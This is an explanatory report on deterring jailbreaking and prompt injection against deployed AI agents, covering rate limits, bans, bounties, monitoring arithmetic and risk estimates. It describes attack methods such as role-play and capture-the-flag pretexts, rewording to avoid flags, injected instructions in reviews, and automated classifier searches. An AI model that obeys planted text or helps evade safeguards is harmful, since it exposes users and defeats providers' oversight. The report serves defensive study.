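# Deterring adversarial probing of deployed language model agents

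## Who probes deployed agents, and what would deter them?

Adversarial probing means sending many inputs to a deployed language model or agent, or planting text where the model will read it, to find what gets past its safeguards. Hobbyists do it for fun, academics do it to publish, companies pay people to do it, and criminals and state-backed groups do it to get something the safeguards block. Providers can strengthen the safeguards, and they can also try to discourage probing with rate limits, account bans, legal terms, hidden markers and decoys, payments for reported flaws, and efforts to identify the people responsible. Whether any of these deterrents changes behaviour depends a good deal on who is probing and what leverage the provider has over them.

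### Models, agents and the text they read

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. It is deployed once a company runs it for other people to use, usually on the company's own servers. Users reach it through a chat page or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send it requests. Either way, the provider sees each request and can refuse, slow or cut off the sender. The provider has no such control over a model that anyone can download. Clifford's *Preventing AI Misuse*, an overview for policymakers, notes that a user can often disable a downloaded model's safeguards by changing a few lines of code.

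Providers train their models to decline certain requests, and many add a safeguard classifier, a separate automated system that blocks inputs or outputs it classifies as harmful. Clifford distinguishes these filters from restrictions based on monitoring. If a filter keeps blocking one user's requests, the provider may flag that user as high-risk, then warn them, reduce their access or ban them. A flag only records that something looked suspicious, whether or not it was blocked.

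A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model into doing what its safeguards should prevent. Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023), in *Summon a Demon and Bind it*, interviewed 28 people who attack models, one of whom challenged friends and family to games such as getting a model to explain how to raise the dead. If the model declines, the player might ask instead for a scene in a stage play where a necromancer teaches an apprentice. If the model then writes out the steps, it has done what it had just declined to do, although nobody is harmed.

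Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) defines agentic AI as systems that reason through complex tasks and carry out multi-step actions without constant human oversight. An agent differs from a chat model mostly in the software around it, which lets the model call tools (send an email, run code, fill in a form), keeps notes from one session to the next as memory, and feeds it outside text such as web pages, files and incoming mail.

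In indirect prompt injection, a stranger hides instructions in a web page, email, file or tool result, and the agent that reads them obeys the stranger instead of its user. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarise a hotel's reviews, one of which includes a line telling any AI reading the page to finish with a recipe for leek soup. If the summary ends with the recipe, the injection has worked. *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026) traces the weakness to the form of the model's input, which is a single sequence of tokens (the fragments of words that models process) with nothing in it to mark which parts are the developer's instructions and which are a hotel review.

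A planted instruction may be harmless, but it could also make an agent with tools forward the user's files, and an agent with memory could carry it into later tasks. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. The targets included Anthropic's browser agent, Claude for Chrome, and one of the methods was memory poisoning.

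### The attacker with an account and the attacker without one

A jailbreaker talks to the model directly, usually through an account that gives the provider a payment method, a history of requests and access it can revoke. An injector writes text for someone else's agent to read, so the account in the logs belongs to the victim, and banning it would punish the wrong person. In 2026, Google's threat intelligence teams searched the public web for known injection patterns to find out whether attackers use indirect injection. A search of customer accounts would mostly have found people whose agents had read the injected pages.

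The division isn't clean, because some jailbreakers work through other people's accounts. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a network the company tracks as Storm-2139, which got into AI services with customer credentials scraped from public sources. The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026) reports that attackers who hijack companies' AI resources have run up fraudulent charges of up to $1 million at some organisations. Suspending a hijacked account stops the intruder but also cuts off the paying customer. Someone attacking a shop's customer-service bot may have no account with the model's provider, which sees only the shop.

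Injectors probably rehearse, because they learn very little when planted text fails. A careful injector will want a copy of the target agent to practise on, and an ordinary account is often enough for that. While rehearsing, the injector is as exposed to rate limits and bans as any jailbreaker.

### Who probes, and why

Inie and colleagues held their interviews in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT's release let anyone attack a model in plain English. Most interviewees attacked models in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun. Many also worried about what the technology might do if nobody tested it in public, and many mentioned the social credit from a good post. A single attack typically took between fifteen minutes and an afternoon.

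An afternoon is not much time, so a modest obstacle might send many hobbyists elsewhere. It might also attract them, since several interviewees treated jailbreaking as a game, and a harder challenge can make a better game. The sample limits what the interviews can show about deterrence, because the researchers recruited people who shared their jailbreaks openly, and they acknowledge that anyone they interviewed was unlikely to confess to a crime.

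Academic probing is now a sizeable field. For *SoK*, a systematic review (2025, last updated May 2026), Hong, Wu and colleagues collected 272 papers on prompt security and assembled 445,752 jailbreak prompts from 48 sources. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. In a second interview study, *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), practitioners gave reasons for doing it that included filling technical gaps, organisational pressure and regulatory demands. Some people are paid for this work, and one of the early hobbyists said, "I want somebody to hire me to do this."

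Resellers let many people use a way around safeguards that only one person had to find. Microsoft divides Storm-2139 into three groups. Creators built the tools for getting around safeguards, providers adapted and supplied them, often at several price levels, and users mostly made sexual images of celebrities. Because only the creators had to search for ways around the safeguards, deterring a user does not slow that search, but deterring a creator might cut the supply to everyone downstream. Google found a similar business behind Xanthorox, an underground service that its sellers advertised as an independent model but that ran on jailbroken commercial APIs.

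Other criminals probe for their own use. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that they are developing injection tools aimed at agents. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the company disrupted operations by financially motivated criminals, suspected state-sponsored groups, commercial spyware vendors, propaganda institutions and politically motivated individuals between December 2025 and August 2026. The report adds that the sophisticated actors among them continuously test Anthropic's safeguards.

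State-backed groups seem to encounter safeguards mainly while pursuing other goals. Google saw no direct attacks on frontier models in 2025 from the state-backed groups it tracks. However, it caught APT31, a group it links to China, telling its model Gemini that it was a security researcher to get help with testing plans against American targets. The May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes another group, UNC2814, that told Gemini to act as a senior security auditor while the group looked for flaws in routers and other devices. Such a group is trying to break into the router, and the safeguard is one of many obstacles that it has salaried staff to work on.

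Rival developers want the model's abilities. In distillation, a developer trains a weaker model on a stronger one's answers, which is a standard technique when the developer owns both. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of drawing over 16 million exchanges from its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The average was roughly 670 exchanges per account, few enough for each to pass for a busy customer. 93.5 The Lloyd reported that by September 2026 Anthropic was accusing seven China-based labs and had linked the largest operation to Alibaba. Much distillation traffic consists of ordinary questions and so isn't really probing, but some of it is. Google describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that pressed Gemini to write out its full internal reasoning, which users normally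 see only in summary.

### Why the logs don't settle it

A request log records the text, time and account of each request, and these can look the same for a spy and a researcher. APT31 said it was a security researcher trying out a particular tool, and a real researcher doing that would type the same sentence. Google said the activity "blurs the line" between a routine security query and hostile reconnaissance.

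Good-faith testers, who probe to find and report flaws while taking care not to cause harm, can also look like attackers. They can't check whether a safeguard works without asking for what it forbids. When refused, they reword the request and try again, perhaps hundreds of times. The targets that hobbyists described to Inie and colleagues included drug recipes, tax evasion and ideas for crimes, which are much the sort of thing safeguard classifiers are built to catch.

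The difference between a tester and an attacker usually appears later and elsewhere, when the tester writes a report or the attacker uses the result. One group used Gemini to research email addresses, and Google learned why from a phishing campaign that targeted those accounts shortly afterwards. Without such outside evidence, a provider has only the prompts and the account's history to go on.

### Denial, punishment and reward

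Joseph Nye's *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017) defines deterrence as dissuading someone from an action by making them believe that its costs to them will exceed its expected benefit. Nye was writing about states and hackers, but his definition also applies to people probing models, as do most of the mechanisms of deterrence he describes.

Denial makes an attack take more time and resources, or makes success less valuable, until the attack no longer looks worthwhile. It works even if nobody ever learns who the attacker is.

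Punishment makes bad consequences such as a lost account, a lawsuit or an arrest more likely. It generally depends on attribution, which means linking probing or misuse to a particular person, group or state. But Nye notes that a defender can punish an unidentified attacker by disclosing the attacker's code so that others can patch against it, which destroys what may have been an expensive tool. A provider that fixes a newly discovered jailbreak imposes a similar loss.

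Deterrence by reward offers the prober something better than the attack would bring. Nye takes the idea from Glenn Snyder, who counted the promise of a reward as deterrence, along with the threat of a sanction. Here it mostly means paying probers to report what they find.

Roughly, a person keeps probing as long as the expected prize is worth more than the effort of the search, the likely penalty and the payment for an honest report combined. The same deterrent can affect people very differently. A bounty might win over a hobbyist but will hardly interest an intelligence service. The Strategist's *Deterrence in cyberspace* argues that a major agency will get through most defences given time, but that good defence combined with a threat of punishment can still change its calculations. Bans may affect honest researchers most, because their work can depend on one account in their own name.

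Detection means that the provider notices an attempt, blocking means that the attempt fails, and deterrence means that someone doesn't make the next attempt, or makes fewer of them. Deterrence depends on what attackers believe, so a trap that nobody suspects can catch an attacker but can't discourage one beforehand. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes its team's work as detecting, investigating, attributing, banning accounts and strengthening defences. A team could do all of that well and still have the people it bans come straight back.

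Google has reported a case in which a refusal blocked a request but did not deter the attacker. The attacker asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a compromised system, and Gemini refused. In the next message, the attacker posed as a contestant in a capture-the-flag event (a legal hacking competition), and Gemini gave useful help. The attacker went on using the same story for several weeks.

It is hard to show that deterrence caused a result because, as Nye says, this requires carefully reconstructing what would have happened otherwise. If flagged attempts fall by half after a wave of bans, some people may have given up, while others may have learned to avoid the flags or moved to another account, provider or model (displacement). These explanations are hard to distinguish using one provider's figures.

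Seven measures recur in attempts to discourage probing. A rate limit caps how many requests an account may send in a given time, and a ban closes the account. Legal terms are rules that users accept when they sign up, and breaking them can lead to a lawsuit. A canary prompt is a unique marker in a model's hidden instructions; if the marker appears elsewhere, the instructions have leaked. A honeytoken is a decoy credential, record or tool that no legitimate task needs, so any use of it signals an attack. A bug bounty pays people who report flaws. The list also includes attribution, which means identifying who did the probing, because a credible threat of punishment usually requires it. The table shows whom each measure can reach, even if it doesn't change what they do.

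| Measure | Jailbreaker with an account | Injector without one | How it could discourage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Yes, slows the search | Only while rehearsing on an account | Denial |
| Account ban | Yes, but weaker if accounts are cheap or stolen | Only the rehearsal account | Denial, with some punishment |
| Legal terms | Yes, by contract | No contract to breach, so only general law applies | Punishment |
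| Canary prompt | Yes, if the jailbreak extracts the hidden instructions | Yes, if the planted text makes the agent leak them | Mainly detection; punishment if someone traces the leak |
| Honeytoken | Yes, if the jailbreaker goes after the decoy | Yes, if the hijacked agent touches the decoy | Denial through wasted effort; punishment if someone traces the attacker |
| Bug bounty | Yes, if the programme accepts jailbreaks | Yes, if the programme accepts injections | Reward |
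| Attribution | Yes, starting from account, payment and network records | Harder, starting from the planted text and where stolen data goes | Makes punishment credible |

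## How much cost makes an attacker give up?

A provider that hopes to deter attackers by making attacks laborious needs to estimate how much effort they will make before giving up. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to do this. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to run in a particular setting. The paper uses the example of a hypothetical developer whose assistant, without safeguards, could help someone cause large-scale harm. The developer measures how long people take to get past the safeguards, then estimates how many attackers would keep trying for that long.

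### From hours of jailbreaking to a risk estimate

The attackers in this calculation are novices, meaning people with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000 to spend. They all follow the same route to harm, such as writing a particular kind of computer virus. Their work counts as an attempt only if it lasts more than two weeks.

Experts on the chosen harm first write a set of requests that a novice would need answered, and a red team tries to get the protected assistant to answer them. The developer scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the assistant would be without safeguards). Plotting requests fulfilled against hours spent gives a "safeguard evasion cost" curve for each red teamer. If someone's curve stays flat for forty hours and then rises sharply, they have probably found a universal jailbreak, which works across a wide range of forbidden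 requests. The developer then combines the curves and extrapolates from them.

Next come the time-cost curves, which show a novice's chance of success after a given amount of work. Experts estimate one curve for a novice with no AI assistant and another for a novice whose assistant has no safeguards. Suppose an unprotected assistant lets a novice get through Q requests an hour, so that r requests take r/Q hours. Getting the same requests past the safeguards takes a further E(r) hours, which the developer reads off the red team's results. The novice then has the same chance of success as before, but reaches it later:

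```
p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)
```

The last ingredient is the willingness-to-pay distribution, whose unit, despite the name, is time. It describes how long novices will work before they stop. The yearly risk is then

```
risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt
```

where a is the number of attempts a year, D is the expected damage from a success, p(t) is the chance of success after t hours, and f(t) is the density of novices who stop at t. The developer works this out once for the protected assistant and once for a world with no assistant. The difference is the uplift, or the harm that the assistant adds. (The printed formula for the world with no assistant contains the unprotected assistant's curve, which looks like a slip.) Safeguards reduce the uplift by pushing success past the point where many novices have already stopped.

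Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions and admit that some are false. They think a developer can still make all of them conservative, so that errors overstate the risk. For example, they assume that attempts are independent, that their number stays the same every year, and that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long things take. They also assume that novices make the same requests in the same order whether or not there are safeguards.

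The calculation fixes the number of attempts, so it leaves out people who are discouraged from starting and could understate deterrence. A bigger problem is that it takes the distribution of how long attackers persist from a survey of experts, when a study of deterrence would need to measure this. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* also treats attackers' willingness as a separate factor, and draws on historical cases and a pilot survey of cybersecurity experts. Clymer and colleagues call their own version a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. It is probably more useful for finding out which inputs matter than for predicting how many people will quit.

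### What a ban adds

Red teamers who keep losing their accounts to bans spend less time looking for jailbreaks, and the results become erratic. The developer therefore closes no accounts in the main evaluation. Instead, it tells red teamers when it would have banned them and adds a penalty to their recorded time.

The developer estimates the size of the penalty with a "ban evaluation", in which a different red team tries to get around the provider's identity checks and open new accounts. Experts then adjust the result for illegal methods that the team can't use. The developer needs to do this only once for a given set of checks, and may be able to use existing studies instead.

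Clymer and colleagues give no figure for the hours a ban costs, so the following example uses invented ones. Suppose that finding a jailbreak takes 2,000 tries, that the provider flags half of them, and that 20 flags close an account. The search produces 1,000 flags and uses up 50 accounts:

```
accounts used = tries × share flagged ÷ flags that close an account
```

If a replacement account costs $20 and takes half an hour to get, the bans add $1,000 and 25 hours to the search. If the provider checks identities, and a replacement costs $300 and takes five hours, the bans add $15,000 and 250 hours. The table changes one input at a time.

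| Change to the invented example | Accounts used | At $20 and half an hour each | At $300 and five hours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | $1,000 and 25 hours | $15,000 and 250 hours |
| 400 tries instead of 2,000 | 10 | $200 and 5 hours | $3,000 and 50 hours |
| 20,000 tries instead of 2,000 | 500 | $10,000 and 250 hours | $150,000 and 2,500 hours |
| Provider flags 5% of tries instead of half | 5 | $100 and 2.5 hours | $1,500 and 25 hours |
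| 5 flags close an account instead of 20 | 200 | $4,000 and 100 hours | $60,000 and 1,000 hours |
| 80 tries on the real target, after practice elsewhere | 2 | $40 and 1 hour | $600 and 10 hours |

The time an attacker needs rises in proportion to the number of tries, the share flagged and the time needed per account, and it doubles if the provider halves the number of flags allowed. The provider sets the flag limit and influences how long it takes to get an account, while the attacker can learn to word requests so that fewer are flagged. An attacker who cuts the flagged share from half to 5% needs only 25 hours even with the accounts that take longer to get, the same time the quicker accounts required when half the requests were flagged.

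Practising on another model undermines the provider's calculation even more. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which measures attacks by the computing power they use, reports that some attacks developed on a stand-in model transfer to the real target for a fraction of the computing power. The example leaves out other burdens on the attacker, such as time spent waiting on rate limits. It also assumes that the provider never links the attacker's accounts.

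We can illustrate how the hours required affect the risk with some more invented figures. A hundred novices a year make an attempt. Fifty stop after 200 hours, thirty after 400 and twenty after 800. With an unprotected assistant, a novice who works for 350 hours has a one-in-ten chance of success, and one who stops sooner has none. Without an assistant, a novice needs 700 hours to get the same chance.

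| Scenario | Hours needed | Novices who last that long | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 700 | 20 | 2 |
| Unprotected assistant | 350 | 50 | 5 |
| Protected, cheap accounts | 375 | 50 | 5 |
| Protected, expensive accounts | 600 | 20 | 2 |

The cheap accounts make no difference, because everyone willing to work for 350 hours is also willing to work for 375. If willingness varied more smoothly, a few people would drop out. The expensive accounts remove all of the uplift. Twenty novices still get past the safeguards, but they would have carried on without an assistant anyway.

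This calculation counts only time. Money matters mainly because it limits who can try. The $15,000 bill is at least half the budget of a novice with at most $30,000, but it matters little to a gang with stolen credit cards.

### One finder, many users

*Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, a proposal from the AI safety group Redwood Research written when Claude 2 and GPT-4 were current, explains why even a weak monitor might stop an individual attacker. If building a biological weapon takes 100 requests and the monitor has a 5% chance of catching each one, the attacker has about a 0.6% chance (0.95^100) of getting through all of them undetected. When the monitor catches a request, the provider bans the attacker and reports them to the FBI.

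The result depends heavily on the number of requests. If ten good answers were enough, about 60% of attackers would succeed without being caught. The calculation also treats each request as independent, but wording that gets past the monitor once will probably get past it again. Redwood Research hopes that several different monitors, combined with bans, would stop attackers from finding such wording.

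The risk also depends on the number of attackers. If 200 people each have a 0.6% chance of succeeding, the provider should expect about one to succeed. Redwood Research suggests shutting the service down, or making the monitoring much more reliable, once the FBI has more than three open investigations into such attempts.

Having many attackers is a bigger problem when they share jailbreaks, because other people can use whatever the luckiest or most stubborn one finds. Where jailbreaks circulate freely, the average novice's patience matters less than that of the most persistent attacker. Suppose that 10,000 people look for a universal jailbreak and the cost drives away 99.9% of them. Ten remain, and only one of them needs to find and publish a jailbreak. If finding it costs $15,000 and 5,000 people then use it, the search costs $3 per user. Storm-2139's users already relied on other people's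 searches in this way.

Clymer and colleagues note that people with no harmful plans of their own may find and share universal jailbreaks. In their example, the developer therefore keeps its red team working after launch, and lets it search the internet and buy jailbreaks on black markets as a novice could. They also simulate what happens if a universal jailbreak suddenly appears and defeats all the safeguards. The risk takes three months to cross the acceptable level, because novices still have a lot of work to do after the safeguards fail. The developer has promised to respond within one month, so it has time to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

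Both periods are example values, and Clymer and colleagues say the one-month promise is arbitrary. They accept that a month would be far too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days. The simulation also assumes the jailbreak doesn't change the rate of attempts. A well-publicised jailbreak could attract people who would never have searched for one, and the risk would then rise faster.

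People who find jailbreaks seem to have a reason to keep them private. *Do Anything Now* (2023), a study of jailbreak prompts in circulation, found that the prompts usually started on Reddit or Discord and reached other websites an average of 23 days later. One family of prompts took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit. In the comments, people asked each other not to post the prompts publicly, to avoid detection.

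The jailbreaks that are easiest for a novice to find are also the easiest for a provider to find, which puts some limit on sharing. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) uses a similar idea in a simulation where novices choose prompts from a public website in proportion to the votes each prompt has received. This assumption seems reasonable, though it isn't based on observing novices. A jailbreak shared privately among twenty careful people may be harder to deal with than a viral post.

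Hobbyists complicate the calculation in another way, because they attack models for fun and the hours spent on the puzzle are part of the reward. Opening fifty accounts is a chore, however, and might deter them more than fifty extra hours of puzzle-solving would. The uplift model counts both kinds of hour equally, which may be reasonable for a novice who wants a weapon but could be badly wrong for the hobbyist who supplies the jailbreak.

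### Cheaper targets elsewhere

An attacker who gives up on one model may try another. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) estimated what it cost in July 2026 to find a universal jailbreak that gets a model to help with mass-casualty weapons or hacking, using combinations of mostly public techniques. The average was about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and calculated with 95% confidence that finding one for a given type of harm in either model, if one exists, would cost at least $14,200.

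These figures cover only API charges for an attacker who already has the researchers' tools. They leave out labour, bans and any attack that adapts to the model's answers, so the ratio between models is more informative than the dollar amounts. Timm and colleagues warn that terrorists who fail with one model could "shop around" for another. How much switching would help depends on their goal, since the random search found no universal jailbreak for biological weapons on any of the four models.

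An easier target limits how much money and time an attacker will spend on a harder one. In the invented example, suppose breaking one model takes $15,000 and 250 hours, and breaking another takes $1,000 and 25 hours. An attacker will choose the harder target only if its extra quality is worth another $14,000 and 225 hours. *Risk Under Pressure* makes the same general point, that real attackers have finite budgets and choose attacks by their return on investment. Displacing an attacker reduces total harm only if the alternative is worse, slower or more expensive overall, though the stricter provider may be pleased either way.

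Open-weight models, which anyone can download, lower the ceiling further because they have no accounts to close and their safeguards can be removed. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) argues that removable safeguards can still be worthwhile, because they deter opportunists who lack the skill or patience to remove them. In its model, the safeguards are worthwhile if the misuse they prevent outweighs the trouble they cause people doing defensive work and any other benefits lost. Either side could be larger, and the model doesn't measure how many opportunists there are. But it suggests that the ceiling differs between attackers, since someone who can't set up a downloaded model may have to turn to another company's chat page instead.

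Displacement isn't inevitable, at least for ordinary crime. *Deterrence*, Nagin's review of research on crime and punishment, discusses nine evaluations of "hot spots" policing, which concentrates officers in the small areas where most crime happens. Seven found significant reductions in crime, and none found that much of it had moved to the surrounding streets. Some of those streets became safer too. But an attacker can often change models in minutes, whereas a drug dealer who changes streets may lose customers. Nye expects good cyber defences to divert some criminals and terrorists to other acts and means, which seems closer to what would happen with attackers who probe models.

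### Does certainty matter more than severity?

Providers can make a mild penalty such as a ban very likely, or they can threaten a much harsher one, such as a lawsuit, but rarely carry it out. Criminologists have studied a similar choice for decades, and Nagin concludes that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment.

Much of the evidence comes from changes in law or policing. In Florida, offending barely fell when people turned 18 and came under the harsher adult courts. California's "three strikes" law cut arrests by about 20% among people who faced 25 years or more for a third serious offence, but the cost of imprisonment probably far exceeded the benefit. By contrast, the threat of a short, almost certain jail term was very effective at getting people to pay overdue fines. In a randomised experiment, roughly doubling police patrols at hot spots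 reduced calls about crime by 6% to 13%.

Some criminologists dispute that severity matters so little, and some blame the statistical methods behind the weak results. Nagin also stresses that certainty works only if the consequence is unpleasant enough. A ban that takes $20 and half an hour to reverse may be almost certain and still deter nobody. Raising that to $300 and five hours could matter a good deal because the penalty starts so low. The research that finds little benefit in extra severity mostly concerns prison sentences that were already long.

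Apprehension also means something different here, because a provider usually catches an account rather than a person. Banning the account takes away a tool but leaves the attacker free. Nagin breaks the certainty of punishment down into the successive probabilities of apprehension, prosecution, conviction and sentence. For a prober, the equivalents might be a flag, a ban, identification and legal action. A provider could make bans nearly certain while having almost no chance of identifying the attacker, and only the account's owner would know how little effect the ban had.

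Attackers also have to believe they are at risk. The National Institute of Justice, a US government research agency, says in its summary of the research that even draconian punishment deters poorly if criminals think they are unlikely to be caught. But believing the risk is greater doesn't always change behaviour. In one study in Nagin's review, young men's estimates of their chance of going to jail for car theft rose by an average of 5.2 percentage points once they reached adulthood, but the study found no convincing change in how much crime they reported committing.

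Nagin thinks police officers deter crime mostly as sentinels, whose presence prevents crimes. Arrest figures miss this effect because a prevented crime leads to no arrest. Ban counts have the same weakness, since a provider with a perfect deterrent would have almost nobody to ban. It is less clear whether hidden monitoring can deter people as a visible officer does. When German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in 1944, robbery rose sharply while fraud changed less, apparently because visible patrols do more to prevent street crime. Probing happens at a keyboard, so it looks more like fraud than street crime.

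An arrest can also damage someone's standing with friends and family, and Nagin notes that this may hurt more than the official penalty. A jailbreaker who works under a pseudonym has little standing to lose and might even enjoy telling others about a ban.

Nye is more optimistic about rare but dramatic punishments. He argues that the authorities needn't catch every cybercriminal, and gives the example of Ross Ulbricht, who received a long prison term for running the dark-web market Silk Road. He offers no evidence that the case made other market operators quit, and Nagin's findings give little reason to expect it. Nye also describes entanglement, a deterrent that needs no prosecution, in which an attacker may hold back because a successful attack would damage something they depend on. He is thinking of countries such as China, whose economy would suffer if it crippled America's. On a much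 smaller scale, a programmer has a reason not to attempt a jailbreak from the AI account they use for paid work, because they could lose it, though someone using a stolen login has no such reason.

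## Do rate limits slow the search for a jailbreak?

An attacker whose search needs more requests than a rate limit allows has to take longer or use more accounts. Published limits are high, largely because providers also use them to keep their servers from overloading.

### What providers cap

Anthropic's *Rate limits*, a guide for API customers, describes separate caps for each model on requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute, as well as a monthly spending cap. The allowance refills continuously, so a limit of 60 requests a minute may be enforced as one request a second. "Ramp limits" stop a customer's usage from jumping far above its recent peak. OpenAI has daily caps as well as per-minute ones. It counts failed requests towards the per-minute cap, so repeatedly resending a request won't work.

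Both companies apply these limits to a whole organisation rather than to each user. Someone probing a shop's customer-service bot therefore uses the shop's allowance, which may be large. OpenAI suggests that businesses set a daily, weekly or monthly limit for each of their own users, and consider cutting off or reviewing anyone who exceeds it.

OpenAI gives three reasons for rate limits: preventing abuse, sharing access fairly and managing load. Its example of abuse is someone flooding the API to disrupt the service, which has little to do with jailbreaks. Anthropic mentions both misuse and capacity. It may also give new organisations lower limits until they have some history, partly to prevent fraud.

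Anthropic publishes three sets of limits. The lowest allows an organisation to send 4,000 requests and 500,000 input tokens a minute to Claude Fable 5.2, and the highest allows 13,000 requests and 4 million input tokens. The lowest monthly spending cap is $500.

### How many tries a jailbreak takes

Suppose that each try has the same chance p of working and that no try affects another. The chance that n tries all fail is (1-p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is

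```
1 - (1 - p)^n
```

If each try has a 1% chance of success, as in an example from *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), the chance that at least one of 90 tries succeeds is about 60%. A rate limit changes how long those 90 tries take, but not the chance that one succeeds. The table uses an invented cap of 1,000 tries a day for one account.

| Chance per try | Tries needed for a 50% chance of success | Time at 1,000 tries a day |
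|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 69 | Same day |
| 1 in 1,000 | 693 | Same day |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 6,900 | A week |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 69,000 | Ten weeks |

A rate limit makes no practical difference until the safeguards are good. Better safeguards also increase the number of tries every attacker needs to find a jailbreak, including attackers with many accounts, while a rate limit only slows each account.

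Real jailbreak attempts are rarely independent. If a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, repeating it a thousand times amounts to one attempt. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) makes this point about attacks that take many samples and keep the first success. The number of samples matters only if the prompts vary or the model's responses are random.

Requests also differ in difficulty. Suppose half of an attacker's requests have a 2% chance of success per try and the rest have none. The average is still 1%, but after 90 tries at each request the attacker can expect answers to about 42% of them instead of 60%, and can never get answers to more than half. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models these differences by drawing each request's chance of success from a beta distribution, which covers values between 0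 and 1 and has two parameters, α and β. The share of requests still unanswered after n tries then falls roughly in proportion to n^(-α), much more slowly than the exponential fall in the simple formula.

In tests of deployed models, the cumulative success rate also levels off with repeated attempts. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, working through a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single prompt injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, about eight would have been enough to reach that level. The research institute AI4I (2026) found that nearly all of its confirmed jailbreaks of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 came from attacks that rewrote the prompt after a refusal. These attacks usually worked within the first one or two rewrites,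 and further rewriting added little, so a rate limit can hardly slow them.

Later tries can also be more likely to succeed than earlier ones, because an attacker can use each result to choose the next prompt. Such an attacker may start with almost no chance of success and improve steadily. An automated search can adjust its prompts this way hundreds of thousands of times.

### What a daily cap would have done

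In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, published *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, which reports that an automated search of this kind found universal jailbreaks for two leading safeguard classifiers. The search took about 660,000 queries and $330 against Anthropic's classifier, and about 800,000 queries and $210 against OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. With some further prompting, the first jailbreak raised the average score on a set of harmful questions from 0% to 68%. The second averaged 75.6%.

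Rate limits alone would have done little to slow AISI's search. At 4,000 requests a minute, 660,000 queries take less than three hours. If each query were 1,000 tokens long, the cap of 500,000 input tokens a minute would extend the search to about 22 hours. The $330 bill would be below Anthropic's lowest published monthly spending cap. However, AISI used accounts that were exempt from bans, and it expects that repeated flags would get a standard account closed.

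Under a far stricter cap of 1,000 queries a day per account, the search of Anthropic's classifier would take 660 days on one account, and Anthropic would probably have replaced the classifier by then. With 100 accounts, it would take 6.6 days, and the search of OpenAI's classifier would take eight. The 24,000 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic attributed to three Chinese laboratories could have made all 660,000 queries in a day, at 28 each.

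So a daily cap mostly makes an attacker pay for accounts. If an account costs $20, as in the earlier invented example, 100 accounts cost $2,000, about six times as much as the queries. That might put off a student but not a funded group.

Rate limits would also restrict honest customers. A business on Anthropic's lowest published limits can send 1,000 requests in 15 seconds, and a cap of 1,000 a day would make many products impossible. A daily cap on blocked requests would restrict these customers less. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version of Anthropic's classifiers that flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic in a month-long trial. At that rate, a company sending 10,000 requests a day would see about five refusals, so a limit of 50 would not affect it. If the classifier blocked half of an attacker's 660,000 queries, the same limit would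 lengthen the search to 6,600 account-days. However, a biology company would reach the limit much sooner than a shoe shop, and so would anyone testing the safeguards in good faith.

People searching by hand are harder to slow. The red team that tested the newer classifiers made about 198,000 attempts in 1,736 hours, or 114 an hour. At that pace, a person would make 912 attempts in eight hours, just under a daily cap of 1,000. On an older version of the classifiers, red teamers found four universal jailbreaks after an average of 27 hours each. At the same pace, 27 hours would be about 3,100 attempts, which the cap would allow in a little over three days.

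That average leaves out everyone who searched and found nothing. The red team made 695,000 attempts on the older version, or about 174,000 for each universal jailbreak. But a rate limit applies to each account separately, so a large group can make that many attempts without anyone reaching the cap. Nobody in the test found a universal jailbreak against the newer classifiers, but this improvement came from better detection, not rate limits.

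An attacker who practices on an open-weight model faces no rate limit until they start attacking the deployed agent. If the practice leaves them needing only a few dozen more tries, they may finish within an hour.

### Limiting what each try reveals

Providers can also limit what an attacker learns from a failed try. The only feedback AISI's search required was whether the classifier had blocked each query, so a provider that could hide this might have made the search much harder.

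Anthropic has mostly moved towards telling users more about why a request was blocked. An earlier version of its API marked a blocked response as a refusal but gave no explanation. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the current system usually gives the policy area, such as biology or cybersecurity, and a short explanation. Some blocked requests can then fall back to a less capable model, and the response includes the name of the model that answered.

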